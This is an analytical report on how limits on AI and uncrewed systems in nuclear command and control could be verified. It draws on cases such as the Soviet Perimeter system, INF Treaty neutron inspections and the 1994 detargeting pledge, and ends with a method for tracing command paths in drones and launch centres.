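# Verifying limits on autonomous systems near nuclear forces

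## Which systems are meant, and what verification has to achieve

Governments and researchers have proposed limits on what artificial intelligence (AI) and uncrewed vehicles may do in or around nuclear forces. One would forbid machines from deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons, and another would keep armed drones away from the submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Verification means finding out whether a state that accepts such a limit keeps it. States have decades of practice at counting each other's missiles but almost none at checking what a computer does inside a command post. Most of the verification methods that researchers have suggested have never been tried on a nuclear system.

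Nine states have nuclear weapons. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) put the total at about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, with about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for possible use. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads, nearly all of them Russian or American, were on ballistic missiles at high alert, according to Global Issues' *Amid Rising Military Tension in War Zones, World’s Nuclear Powers are Modernizing* (2026). These missiles can launch within minutes of an order, so any steps that people or machines take before the order also happen quickly.

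### From warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, networks, people and procedures a state uses to detect attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) cites estimates of more than 200 ground, space and airborne systems for the United States alone. A U.S. Air Force instruction divides NC3 into five functions: situation monitoring, planning, decision making, force direction (getting orders to the weapons) and force management (assigning, maintaining and training the units). Other states define NC3 differently. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) notes that in China the term refers mainly to the software and applications of command systems.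 A treaty that said "no AI in NC3" without defining the term would therefore restrict different things in the United States and China.

Infrared satellites detect the exhaust heat of a rising missile, and ground radars detect the missile later, once it has climbed above their horizon. Officers then have to judge whether the signals indicate an attack. This judgement has gone wrong, or nearly gone wrong, more than once. In September 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. In November 1979 somebody loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, and recognising the mistake required information from outside the sensor data. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI fed all the sensor data would almost certainly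 have taken the tape for a real attack, because a good training tape contains the same data a real attack would produce.

The next stage is the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the United States, only the president can order their use, after a briefing that covers the likelihood of achieving the objective and the diplomatic, strategic, operational and legal consequences, according to a U.S. Department of Defense handbook. In India, a Political Council under the prime minister has this authority. In China, the top military commission has it, and its orders would probably go straight to the launch units, according to research cited in Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026).

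The next stage is transmission. In every arrangement that Lin knows of, the leader has no launch button, and the order passes down a human chain of command, whose members must also stop any launch that was not properly ordered. The last stage is delivery by missile, bomber or submarine. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target. A state that plans to fire before incoming warheads land (a policy called launch on warning) must complete every step from detection through transmission in less time than that.

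An autonomous system, by the usual definition, is a machine that carries out a task, once started, without further human direction. A ballistic missile fits this definition because it guides itself after launch and nobody can call it back, yet no one proposes to ban inertial guidance. The word "autonomous" therefore means little unless the task is specified. The tasks at issue fall into three groups, according to where the machine is located.

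### Inside the command system, inside the weapon, and nearby

The autonomous system can be software inside NC3. Su and colleagues group the existing and potential uses of such software under strategic warning, targeting and decision support. Decision support means collecting and analysing information for commanders and suggesting options to them. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes one example, a machine-learning program that the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The program uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, so that operators have fewer false tracks to deal with.

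A newer project better shows the difficulty for an inspector, though its sponsor has not described it as nuclear and has so far only asked for bids. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wants software to fuse radar, video, satellite imagery and classified reports into alerts within five seconds. Each alert would carry a confidence score and should support three arrangements: an analyst who must act on it, a human who supervises and can step in, or a fully automated workflow. The same program could therefore have a permitted role or a forbidden one, depending on how its owner connects it.

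Hardly anyone in government wants to keep AI out of NC3 altogether. Chris McGuire, a former US arms control official, told ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that a blanket ban would be "profoundly wrong" because AI could greatly improve warning and detection, and that the line should be drawn at the decision to use nuclear weapons. Hruby and Miller (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear-Weapon Systems* by rating each use separately. They consider AI for reliable communications and decision support relatively low in risk and probably stabilising, but automated retaliatory launch highly dangerous. All three want a limit on role, meaning a rule about which functions a machine may perform, rather than a limit on the number of machines.

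The delivery system can also be autonomous. Russia's Poseidon is an uncrewed, nuclear-powered and nuclear-armed torpedo the size of a small submarine. Russian television showed a drawing of it in 2015, apparently by accident, and President Vladimir Putin announced it in 2018. In October 2025 he said that a submarine had launched one and that its reactor had run. The account of that test is Russia's own. A vehicle meant to cross an ocean at depth, where radio barely reaches, has to steer itself for most of the way. It is not publicly known whether Poseidon can choose among targets, wait near a coast for an order, or accept a recall. Hruby and Miller write that such vehicles still have difficulty recognising objects reliably, reacting in real time, planning a route without satellite navigation and resisting cyberattack. They favour a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons until the technology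 has proved itself. Outsiders can see the submarines that carry Poseidon, but they cannot observe the rules in its software.

Another category is uncrewed systems that operate near the command network or the nuclear arsenal but belong to neither. An uncrewed system is a vehicle with nobody aboard, whether it is steered remotely or steers itself. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases and hit long-range bombers, including a type that can carry nuclear cruise missiles. Ukraine attacked the bombers because they were firing conventional missiles at its cities, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. A year earlier Ukrainian drones had damaged a radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, that watches for missile attack. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons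 during its 2025 war with Pakistan, and presents the attack as a case of autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting. He names neither the site nor the weapon, so the Ukrainian cases are stronger evidence.

Concerns about autonomous systems at sea and in orbit still go beyond what the public record shows. Missile submarines survive by hiding, and Lin describes how AI combined with better sensors might find them. Lin also describes how an AI with authority to attack satellites in a conventional war might blind an adversary's nuclear forces without anyone intending it. Undersea vehicles could trail a submarine, and a small satellite could park beside one that watches for launches. Saalman summarises a 2018 report from Tsinghua University that describes Chinese and Russian concern that the United States will learn to track mobile missile launchers. A 2024 report from an American nuclear weapons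 laboratory, also in her survey, raises concerns about AI and the US submarine fleet and suggests the same kind of launcher as a possible remedy.

Some of the vehicles that approach nuclear forces contain no AI. A drone flown by remote control threatens a launcher as much as one that flies itself, so the natural limit here is on where a vehicle may go (an exclusion zone, for instance) rather than on what its software decides. Such a limit may be easier to verify, since sensors outside the vehicle can measure its position.

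### Perimeter

The one widely documented case of partial automation in the launch chain predates modern AI. Soviet engineers built Perimeter out of fear that an American strike on Moscow would kill the leadership before it could order a reply. The system went on duty in 1985, and Western writers often call it the Dead Hand. The account below roughly follows David Hoffman's 2009 history, *The Dead Hand*, which draws on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system.

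In a crisis the General Staff would switch Perimeter on. The system would then use light, radiation and seismic sensors to look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and would check whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, it would pass launch authority to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could then fire command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and, as they flew over the country, broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

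On this account, people acted twice, once to switch the system on and once in the bunker, while the machine judged whether the condition for handing over authority had been met. Sources disagree about whether the system always needed the bunker crew. Hoffman reports that the designers considered a version with no crew and rejected it, while other descriptions, some of them in the Russian press, include a fully automatic mode. Hoffman's version is better sourced because it rests on a named insider who described the steps in detail. It is also unclear what Russia runs today. The commander of its missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty, but outsiders do not know how far Russia has rebuilt it since, or with what software.

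The two versions would be hard to verify because they would look much the same from outside. Both have sensors, a bunker, radio links and rockets. They differ in whether the last command needs a person, and a satellite photograph cannot show that. Even the crewed version would fit poorly with a rule that "a human decides", because the officers in the bunker would have had little to base a decision on except information from the machine.

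### Why limits, and what is known in 2026

Those who want limits fear that a machine's error, or a leader's misplaced trust in its output, could turn a false alarm into a war, and that faster machines will leave less time to question the alarm. They also fear that machines outside the nuclear forces will threaten the weapons a state keeps for retaliation. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* links this danger to autonomy in conventional systems. A state that expects to lose its retaliatory weapons has a reason to fire them early.

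Most current uses of AI in nuclear forces are secret. Agahi describes US early warning as semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking and human operators interpreting. According to Lin, the public did not know as of 2025 how any particular state used AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command. Saalman found many applications in official papers, technical journals and the trade press for China, India and the United States, but a large share of these concern maintenance, simulation, missile guidance, stockpile management and aircraft that might fly alongside nuclear bombers. Few are part of the process that leads from a warning to an order. The United States publishes the most, China publishes much less, and Indian officials have declined to discuss the subject.

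Observers disagree about how quickly militaries are bringing AI into nuclear command. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to do so. The analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear uses at the Pentagon are "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though they cite some progress in NC3 cybersecurity. Their slower picture seems more likely for the United States, because they name a specific use and Kimball does not. There is too little public evidence to judge the pace in Russia or China. No state has announced that a machine may decide to launch, and in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents jointly affirmed human control of that decision.

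### What verification is for

The United Nations defines verification as collecting, collating and analysing information in order to judge whether a party complies with its obligations. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, adopts that wording and warns that confusion is especially easy here because software engineers use the same word for checking that a program behaves as its designers intended. A launch program could pass every engineering test and still break a treaty if the treaty forbids what it was designed to do. Monitoring is the narrower activity of gathering the information. The judgement comes afterwards, and two governments can judge the same sensor record differently.

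Verification should detect violations, deter them, and build confidence by letting compliant states show that they comply. It can achieve some of these aims without achieving the others. Deterrence, for example, only requires that a potential cheat be unsure of getting away with it. Mittelsteadt assumes that any state with enough will and money could fool a given method, but thinks imperfect methods are still worth having because they raise the cost of cheating.

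The usual standard for how good verification must be comes from Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control and defended the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles before the Senate. As Mittelsteadt quotes him, verification is effective when, if the other side broke the limits "in any militarily significant way", one's own side would detect it in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the violator the benefit.

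The first test is whether a violation would be militarily significant. Under a missile treaty, a handful of hidden missiles beside a thousand declared ones changes little, so verification can miss them and still pass. Counting is a poor way to judge significance when the limit applies to a system's role. A single program in one command centre might control every missile a country owns, while a dozen survey drones off a submarine base might have no military significance. The parties would have to agree beforehand which functions and which approaches count.

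Lin concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". He argues that satellites could detect a state digging silos and building submarines, but nobody can tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code that runs on it, and a determined cheat could disguise the code. Mittelsteadt, who writes about military machines such as drones rather than nuclear command, thinks inspectors could learn enough from the few parts of a machine that perform the restricted function. He offers his methods as possibilities for engineers to examine. The disagreement depends largely on how narrow a limit can be and still be worth having.

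Whether a violation is detected "in time" depends on what arms controllers call breakout time, which is how long a state needs to go from compliance to a useful violation. Building a new field of silos takes years, so yearly inspections are enough. A state that has forbidden software ready might need only the time it takes to install it, so an inspection the month before would not help. An armed drone falls between these cases because it has to travel.

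The remaining part of the test is what the injured side could do with its knowledge. If a drone has come too close, the submarine can change course or the launchers can disperse, and the drone loses its advantage. A state that learned its rival had given a machine the power to launch would have no comparable response. Copying the machine would add a second danger, and a strike to remove it might trigger a launch. The state would gain little beyond knowing that false alarms on the other side had become more dangerous, which would give it a reason to avoid causing one.

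## Turning a limit on role into something that can be checked

The best-known limit on machines in nuclear forces is a single sentence from a meeting between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Lima in November 2024. The two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use ...", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point. American and Chinese scholars had laid the groundwork in five years of unofficial talks, according to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*.

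The sentence comes from the two governments' accounts of a meeting. It defines no terms, lists no systems, and provides for no data exchange or right of inspection. Governments have found it fairly easy to disavow a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but they have made no formal commitment to renounce one, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Kimball wants the major nuclear-armed states to make that commitment, ideally in a binding agreement. If they did so in the 2024 wording and let inspectors in, the inspectors would need to know what to look for.

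### What "human control over the decision" covers

On a narrow reading, a person must give the order to launch. Inspectors would trace the path of the order and look for a point where it stops until somebody enters a code or turns a key. They would also need to confirm that no program could send the same signal by another route.

Automation after that point would not concern them. Blair (1997), in *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting*, told a congressional subcommittee that the Russian General Staff could fire land-based missiles by remote control from war rooms near Moscow, bypassing the launch crews. This chain of people is much shorter than the one Lin describes, but it would satisfy a rule about the decision because a person still makes it.

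A broader reading requires the person to understand what they are deciding. American policy uses the related phrase "human in the loop", which in practice has meant a human who can "verify and analyze the information" that the command system provides, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*. A working code lock would not show whether anyone could question a warning in the time available, so an inspector would need evidence about human practice, such as how long leaders have, what they see besides the machine's output, and how often they reject an alarm in exercises. Blair estimated that Russian launch-on-warning procedures allowed three or four minutes to detect an attack and another three or four for the top leadership to decide.

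The wording also leaves open when the human must decide. A leader could order in advance that a machine launch under set conditions, as in the automatic mode that some accounts attribute to Perimeter. One government might call that human control because a person chose the conditions, while another might call it a machine decision because nobody judged the situation when it arose. An inspector who found such a system could describe it accurately but not be able to say whether it broke the rule.

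*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the American think tank CNAS, compares historical attempts to restrain weapons and finds that simple prohibitions such as "no gas" last better than rules with exceptions. "No machine launch" is just as simple to state but harder to verify. Soldiers under a gas attack know that the enemy has used gas, but a state may never learn whether a machine or a person ordered the missile that hit it.

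A ban on a weapon's purpose can still hold without measurements. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point to the ban on lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, which sets no limit on a laser's power and has held so far. CNAS attributes part of this success to the ban's narrow scope, since armies may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. Armies gave up little by accepting the ban, and most governments may likewise see little use in a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself. For them, a plain promise could be enough. It is less likely to be enough for a government that fears a first strike will kill its leaders, as the Soviet government did when it built Perimeter.

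### Five rules and the evidence for each

The scholars' talks that preceded the 2024 statement have since produced more specific proposals. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published theirs in September 2026 as *Advancing human control of military AI*, which the Straits Times summarises in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Sisson would give humans sole authority to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different degrees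 of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

An inspector might need different evidence for each version of the cyber rule. Under Sisson's wording, a person has to start the attack, and software may apparently carry it out. One authorisation record per operation could serve as evidence. Jiang's wording could also cover an attack that a person started but in which the software chose the targets. Checking that would require a record of what the software did at each step, or access to the software itself.

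The attacker would hold such evidence. The victim might find traces of an intrusion in its own network, but they would not show whether a person had approved it. Sisson warns that a country under attack might struggle to tell a malfunction from an order. Jiang proposes a military hotline for such cases, on which a government could explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. That might calm a crisis, but it is weak verification because the information comes from the state under suspicion. A hotline also helps only if the other side answers, and Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused American calls on the existing line during the balloon incident of February 2023.

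The table lists these two red lines alongside three other rules that researchers have discussed, with the evidence inspectors might seek for each. As far as the public record shows, all five rules are proposals, and no state has agreed to supply that evidence.

| Proposed rule | Physical feature or location | Wiring or software state | Record or human practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine may decide to launch nuclear weapons | Almost none visible from outside | A lock that only a person can release; no program able to send the order by another route | Logs of orders; launch procedures; conduct in exercises |
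| No autonomous attack on NC3 | Damage, and the path of a drone or missile; neither shows who chose the target | Software that selects targets or starts an intrusion | Authorisation for each operation; instructions to operators |
| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles | Radiation from the payload; size of the weapon bay; guarded storage nearby | Circuits for arming and releasing a nuclear weapon | Warhead handling records; crew training |
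| No armed uncrewed systems in a given area | Position and track; weapons carried outside the hull or airframe | Contents of a closed bay; a programmed boundary | Mission logs; patrol orders |
| Disclosure of AI functions in nuclear forces | Almost none | Installed software, compared with the declared list | The declaration; purchasing and training documents |

Rules about payload and place are the easiest for outsiders to check, but a single word can make even these rules hard to verify. Radar may show that a drone has entered an area without showing whether it is armed. A rule that excluded every uncrewed vehicle from the area would be easier to check than one that excluded only armed vehicles, but it would also keep out survey and rescue craft. The rule on payloads would have to exempt ballistic missiles, which are also uncrewed.

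Disclosure looks like the mildest of the five, yet neither of the two leading AI powers practises it. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) describes both the United States and China as opaque about the role of AI in nuclear command. Perry World House sees an advantage in the technology's commercial origins because its standards and testing practices are partly public, so an agreement could refer to them without exposing a classified program. An agreed format for declarations might start with those standards and practices.

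Inspectors could compare a declared function with the installed software, but they would have nothing to compare if a function were left off the list. Nuclear inspectors have had the same problem: the international system for checking civilian nuclear material concentrated on the facilities that states declared, and repeatedly missed secret ones (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). States strengthened that system after Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections.

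### The SS-25 and the SS-20

Nuclear verification has mostly dealt with objects. Baker explains that under some of the treaties limiting American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, each side watched the other's launchers with satellites. Under others, both sides also declared the number, type and location of their weapons, and inspectors visited to count and measure them. For test bans, a network of stations detects acoustic waves and airborne particles from explosions. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest system of each kind, which is a good record, although it cannot include undiscovered violations.

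The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows how a well-chosen measurement can make a limit checkable. The State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* describes the banned class as ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, which included the Soviet SS-20. The treaty did not cover the SS-25, which could fly 10,500 kilometres, and the Soviet Union intended to station SS-25s at some former SS-20 bases. Both missiles travelled on trucks, and American negotiators feared that the SS-25's sealed canister might conceal an SS-20.

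Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, call the two missiles "externally identical", which seems to overstate the resemblance. The Moscow Times (2012) describes the SS-25 as slightly larger. That fits the American fear better, because a smaller missile could be hidden inside a container built for a bigger one.

The negotiators found that they could tell the missiles apart by their warheads, because the SS-20 carried three and the SS-25 carried one. Plutonium emits neutrons continuously, and fast neutrons pass through the wall of a canister, so a detector outside could distinguish one warhead from three. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a 1989 conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, cites two paragraphs of the treaty's inspection protocol as the source of the right to take such readings.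 No other verification provision in the treaty dealt with the weapons' nuclear components.

*Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, an official history available from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the procedure. In the summer of 1989 an American team visited one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base and took benchmark readings, which their Soviet escorts confirmed on the spot. In December the two governments agreed on how later teams would take measurements. Inspectors could place their detector only outside the canister, the host could watch throughout, and both sides recorded the data.

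The inspectors then compared each reading with the benchmark. If it differed by no more than 50 per cent, the missile passed. Otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister and let the inspectors look inside. The margin could be this wide because three similar warheads should emit about three times as many neutrons as one. Even if every missile passed, the inspectors could pick one canister at random and have it opened. This covered a weakness in the measurement, since an SS-20 carrying a single warhead might have passed the neutron test.

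The two types of missile that the treaty distinguished happened to differ in the radiation they emitted. The Soviets could not remove that difference with a software command, and the Americans could detect it without learning how the warhead worked. According to Sandia Lab News, two later treaties on long-range weapons, START and New START, adopted the same equipment. Under New START, inspectors used neutron detectors to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear.

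This last use could be applied almost unchanged to a ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed vehicles. A state would declare a vehicle's payload non-nuclear, and inspectors would hold a detector against the hull. No published account describes anyone trying this on an armed drone or an uncrewed submarine. Poseidon would probably be hard to check this way, because its reactor also produces radiation. A reading that detected no nuclear weapon would also cover only the payload aboard that day.

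### One drone under two kinds of control

No comparable reading exists for AI. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, observe that nuclear checks rely on physical measurements that trained experts can validate against objective standards. Researchers hope to find something similar by translating the inner workings of AI models into concepts people understand, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods do not yet give evidence that experts would generally accept. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a "smart" weapon may look much like a "dumb" one, and that an inspector who can see a vehicle's sensors may not be able to see the algorithm that uses them.

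On a small armed drone under remote control, a camera sends video by radio to an operator, who sends back commands to turn, descend or fire. A computer on the drone converts those commands into signals for the motors and the weapon. Under autonomous control, a program on the drone analyses the same video and issues the same commands to the same computer. The airframe, camera, motors and explosive can stay the same, and so can the electronics if the onboard processor is fast enough for both jobs. The owner then only has to change which source of commands the computer accepts.

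Inspectors could sometimes prove from a drone's parts that it must be autonomous, but they could hardly ever prove that a human would be in control. If a drone has no radio receiver, nobody can steer it after launch unless it trails a cable. If it has a receiver, it may be under remote control, or it may fly itself and use the radio to report home. The processor is not much better evidence, because remotely controlled drones also need computing power to stay level and compress video.

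The same ambiguity exists inside a command post. Someone who inspected the servers for the Pentagon's planned threat-alert software would see the same machines whether or not an analyst had to act on the alerts.

Counting computer chips would not help much either. Baker is cautiously optimistic about verifying AI agreements, but his argument covers only the training of large models on thousands of specialised chips. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a trained model generally needs far less computing power to run than it took to train. A state could train a model under full inspection and later run a copy in a command post, where its role would depend on what it was connected to.

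Lamberth and Scharre suggest that a treaty could restrict features that are easy to see and hard to change, such as size, endurance or payload, instead of software, which can't be seen. States worried about swarms of small autonomous drones that attack people could ban all small armed drones. The INF Treaty similarly banned whole classes of missile; a ban on only those with nuclear warheads would have been harder to verify. But such a rule also forbids systems nobody objects to, and a military that values them may refuse to sign.

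They also consider rules on behaviour. An agreement might specify how an uncrewed ship must act near other vessels without regulating the software that controls it. They expect this approach to fail for nuclear command, because an adversary probably could not observe the role AI plays there. Kimball proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. If a firebreak were a separate device, inspectors would have an object to examine. Kimball does not specify a design, and inspectors would still have to establish that the device could not be bypassed.

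### The 1994 detargeting pledge

Nuclear states have once before made a promise to each other about what their computers contain. In Moscow on 14 January 1994, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that they would "detarget" their strategic missiles by 30 May. According to the text in the White House's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994), this meant that the two countries would no longer operate their nuclear forces day to day on the presumption that they were adversaries.

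A White House statement (1994) explained that missiles could fly to any of several targets stored in weapon-system computers, and that detargeting meant changing the control settings, which were data. Three of the four American missile types would hold no targeting information. The oldest, Minuteman III, needed a constant reference for its guidance system, so the Air Force would set it to points in the ocean. Russia told the United States that its own measures were comparable, but American officials could not confirm this.

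When the work was complete, a spokeswoman for the Defense Department (1994) called the step an important symbol but said that it could not be "actively verified" and that crews could retarget the missiles "fairly quickly" if they had to.

Blair testified in 1997 that Russian missiles were on what their operators called a zero flight plan but kept their wartime targets in memory. He said the General Staff could re-aim all its silo-based missiles at the United States in ten seconds by sending one order over a computer network named Signal-A, and that American missiles could switch back just as fast. The agreement did not provide for verification, so nobody outside Russia knew for certain what the Russian military had done.

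The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting a Very Small Comfort*, a newspaper commentary, disagrees about the American side, suggesting that retargeting the Minuteman III would take a while because each warhead had a different fixed target. Blair's figure of ten seconds is more convincing, because he specialised in nuclear command and the White House's statement had described several targets already stored in the computers, so a crew would only need to select one. It is still one expert's estimate, and neither government published a figure. Inspections could not be frequent enough to guard against a breakout time anywhere near that short.

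The Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997) reports that defenders of the pledge said it marked a better relationship and meant that a missile launched by accident would no longer hit a strategic target. Blair accepted the second point only for American missiles, which would land in the ocean after an accidental launch. A Russian missile, he said, would automatically return to its main wartime target. If he was right, the two countries had carried out the same promise differently, and a right to inspect might have exposed the difference in 1994.

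Both governments could accept the detargeting pledge without inspection because a secret breach would have gained the violator only ten seconds, which fails Nitze's test of military significance. A rule against machine launch would present inspectors with a similar problem, since either promise can depend on a setting that an operator can reverse from a keyboard. Detargeting shows that rivals will exchange unverified promises about software when a breach would hardly matter, but this offers little reassurance about machine launch, where the stakes are far higher.

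In Paris in May 1997, Yeltsin announced that Russia would remove the warheads from its missiles aimed at NATO countries. His aides quickly explained that he had meant only that Russia would stop targeting those countries. Inspectors could have checked whether the warheads were gone by looking under the missiles' nose cones. Putting the warheads back would have required crews and vehicles, and would have taken much longer than the ten seconds needed to retarget a missile.

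## Inspecting the equipment: closed parts, open parts and chips

An inspector checking the detargeting pledge would have needed to look inside some of the most secret computers in Russia and the United States. Many experts have assumed that verifying a limit on AI would require even wider access, because any component that stayed closed might hide a program that controls the weapon. Militaries are unlikely to agree to such access, and inspectors who received it would find machine-learned models that even their makers cannot interpret. Mittelsteadt proposed a method for avoiding this problem in 2021. The public record contains no trial of his method on a drone or on anything nuclear.

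### Tracing commands instead of looking for AI

Mittelsteadt treats the machine as a set of subsystems. A drone has subsystems for sensing, communications, navigation, targeting and firing, often with separate programs, and an operating system that coordinates them. The parties agree which functions a human must control and which subsystems perform them. Those subsystems become verification zones, whose code and hardware inspectors may examine. Everything else, normally including the operating system, becomes a quarantine zone that stays closed to inspectors.

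Inspectors then assume that every quarantine zone contains AI, so the owner does not have to prove that a secret computer is free of AI, and the inspectors do not have to understand how it works. The inspectors examine the verification zone for AI and trace every source of commands that can enter it. If a command can come from a quarantine zone, they count the function as possibly under AI control. If commands can come only from another verification zone, where a person enters them, the function passes.

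The last step is to examine the checkpoint, an interface that controls which commands can enter a verification zone and where they can come from. Forcing all commands through one point may slow the machine, but it gives inspectors one fairly short program to read.

The method checks how the machine's parts are connected rather than what its programs are. An engineer could draw the machine as boxes and arrows and look for any route from a quarantine zone to the weapon that does not pass through a person. The machine passes if no such route exists. A fail shows only that a machine might be in control, because the quarantine zone may contain nothing more complex than a fuel gauge.

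Mittelsteadt expects that designers who know rivals will see inside verification zones will keep secret technology out of them and seek their advantage elsewhere. That seems plausible for a drone's bomb release, but less so for nuclear launch equipment, because the codes and locks that prevent unauthorised use are themselves secret and sit in the equipment that inspectors would most want to open.

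### Air gaps, one-way links and mixed checkpoints

The surest way to keep commands out of a verification zone is to have no wired or radio link between it and the outside. Engineers call this an air gap, and an inspector can check it by following cables and looking for radio equipment. But few military systems can be isolated this way. A launch centre, for example, has to report whether its missiles are ready.

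A one-way data link, or data diode, can carry such reports. In a common design, an optical fibre has a light source at one end and a light detector at the other, with no fibre for the return direction, so data cannot come back whatever the software at either end does. Industrial plants and classified networks already use these devices against hackers. Mittelsteadt does not discuss them, and their use in an arms agreement would be new. Inspectors would have to check which way the link points, since a link into the launch equipment could carry a command.

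Mittelsteadt also describes a "centaur" checkpoint, which gives different sources different powers. A navigation AI in a quarantine zone could send target coordinates to the weapon, but the checkpoint would stop it from sending the instruction to fire.

Whether this keeps a human in control depends on whether the AI can change the coordinates after an operator approves them. If the checkpoint freezes the coordinates once they are approved, a person has chosen the target. If the AI can still send new ones, the weapon may hit a place the operator did not approve. The checkpoint would therefore have to tie each fire command to one set of coordinates.

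Research on drone security gives other reasons not to sort commands by type alone. Many drones take orders in MAVLink, a protocol with more than 300 commands. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes correctly formed commands that can wreck a drone, such as one that opens the parachute during a climb. *From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors* (2026) describes a fault that let a drone accept fewer waypoints than its ground station had announced and fly a mixture of its old and new routes. On an armed drone, a similar fault could leave the weapon with coordinates that nobody had approved for that mission.

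Amorim and colleagues built something close to a mixed checkpoint. They put a drone's networking software and flight-control software in separate compartments using seL4, an operating-system core with a mathematical proof that one compartment cannot interfere with another. Messages pass between the compartments through shared memory, and a monitor checks their order and contents before the flight software receives them. The team ran the design in simulation with two widely used autopilots. They intended it to protect a drone's owner from intruders. In arms control, the owner is the party being checked and also builds the checkpoint, so the design would have to convince people who do not trust its builders.

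### An armed drone

Mittelsteadt's example is a drone whose owner has promised that it cannot use force without a human. The weapon-release subsystem is a verification zone, and the fuel system is one of many quarantine zones. An inspector looks for AI in the release subsystem and then traces its inputs.

Suppose two lines carry data into the release subsystem. One comes from the navigation computer, and a mixed checkpoint lets only coordinates through. The other comes from the radio, which delivers the operator's command to fire. Military radios contain secret encryption equipment, so the owner will want to make the radio a quarantine zone. The inspector must then assume that AI inside the radio could generate a fire command itself, so the drone fails the inspection even if a person controls it.

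A digital signature could prevent the radio from forging a fire command. The operator's terminal would attach to each fire command a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute, and the checkpoint would reject any command without a valid code. But a program in the ground station that had the key could also send valid fire commands. Inspecting the drone alone therefore cannot establish human control, and inspectors would also have to open the part of the ground station that holds the key.

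### A hypothetical launch-control centre

In this invented case, a state has promised that no machine may order a nuclear launch. Its warning computer combines satellite and radar data, estimates the probability of an attack, and shows the estimate with suggested responses on a screen in the national command post. The leader can send an order from there to a launch-control centre, where two officers check its code and turn their keys.

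Inspectors treat the key console, the circuit that releases the launch signal and the cables to the missiles as a verification zone, and the warning computer as a quarantine zone. Apart from the missile cables, three lines connect the console to the outside. One supplies power, another sends missile status out through a one-way link, and the third brings in target data through a checkpoint that accepts nothing else. The leader's order comes out of a separate printer rather than entering the console, and the officers have to act on it by hand.

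If the inspectors have found every line, they can conclude that no machine command reaches the launch equipment. That would rule out, at this site, the fully automatic mode that some accounts attribute to Perimeter.

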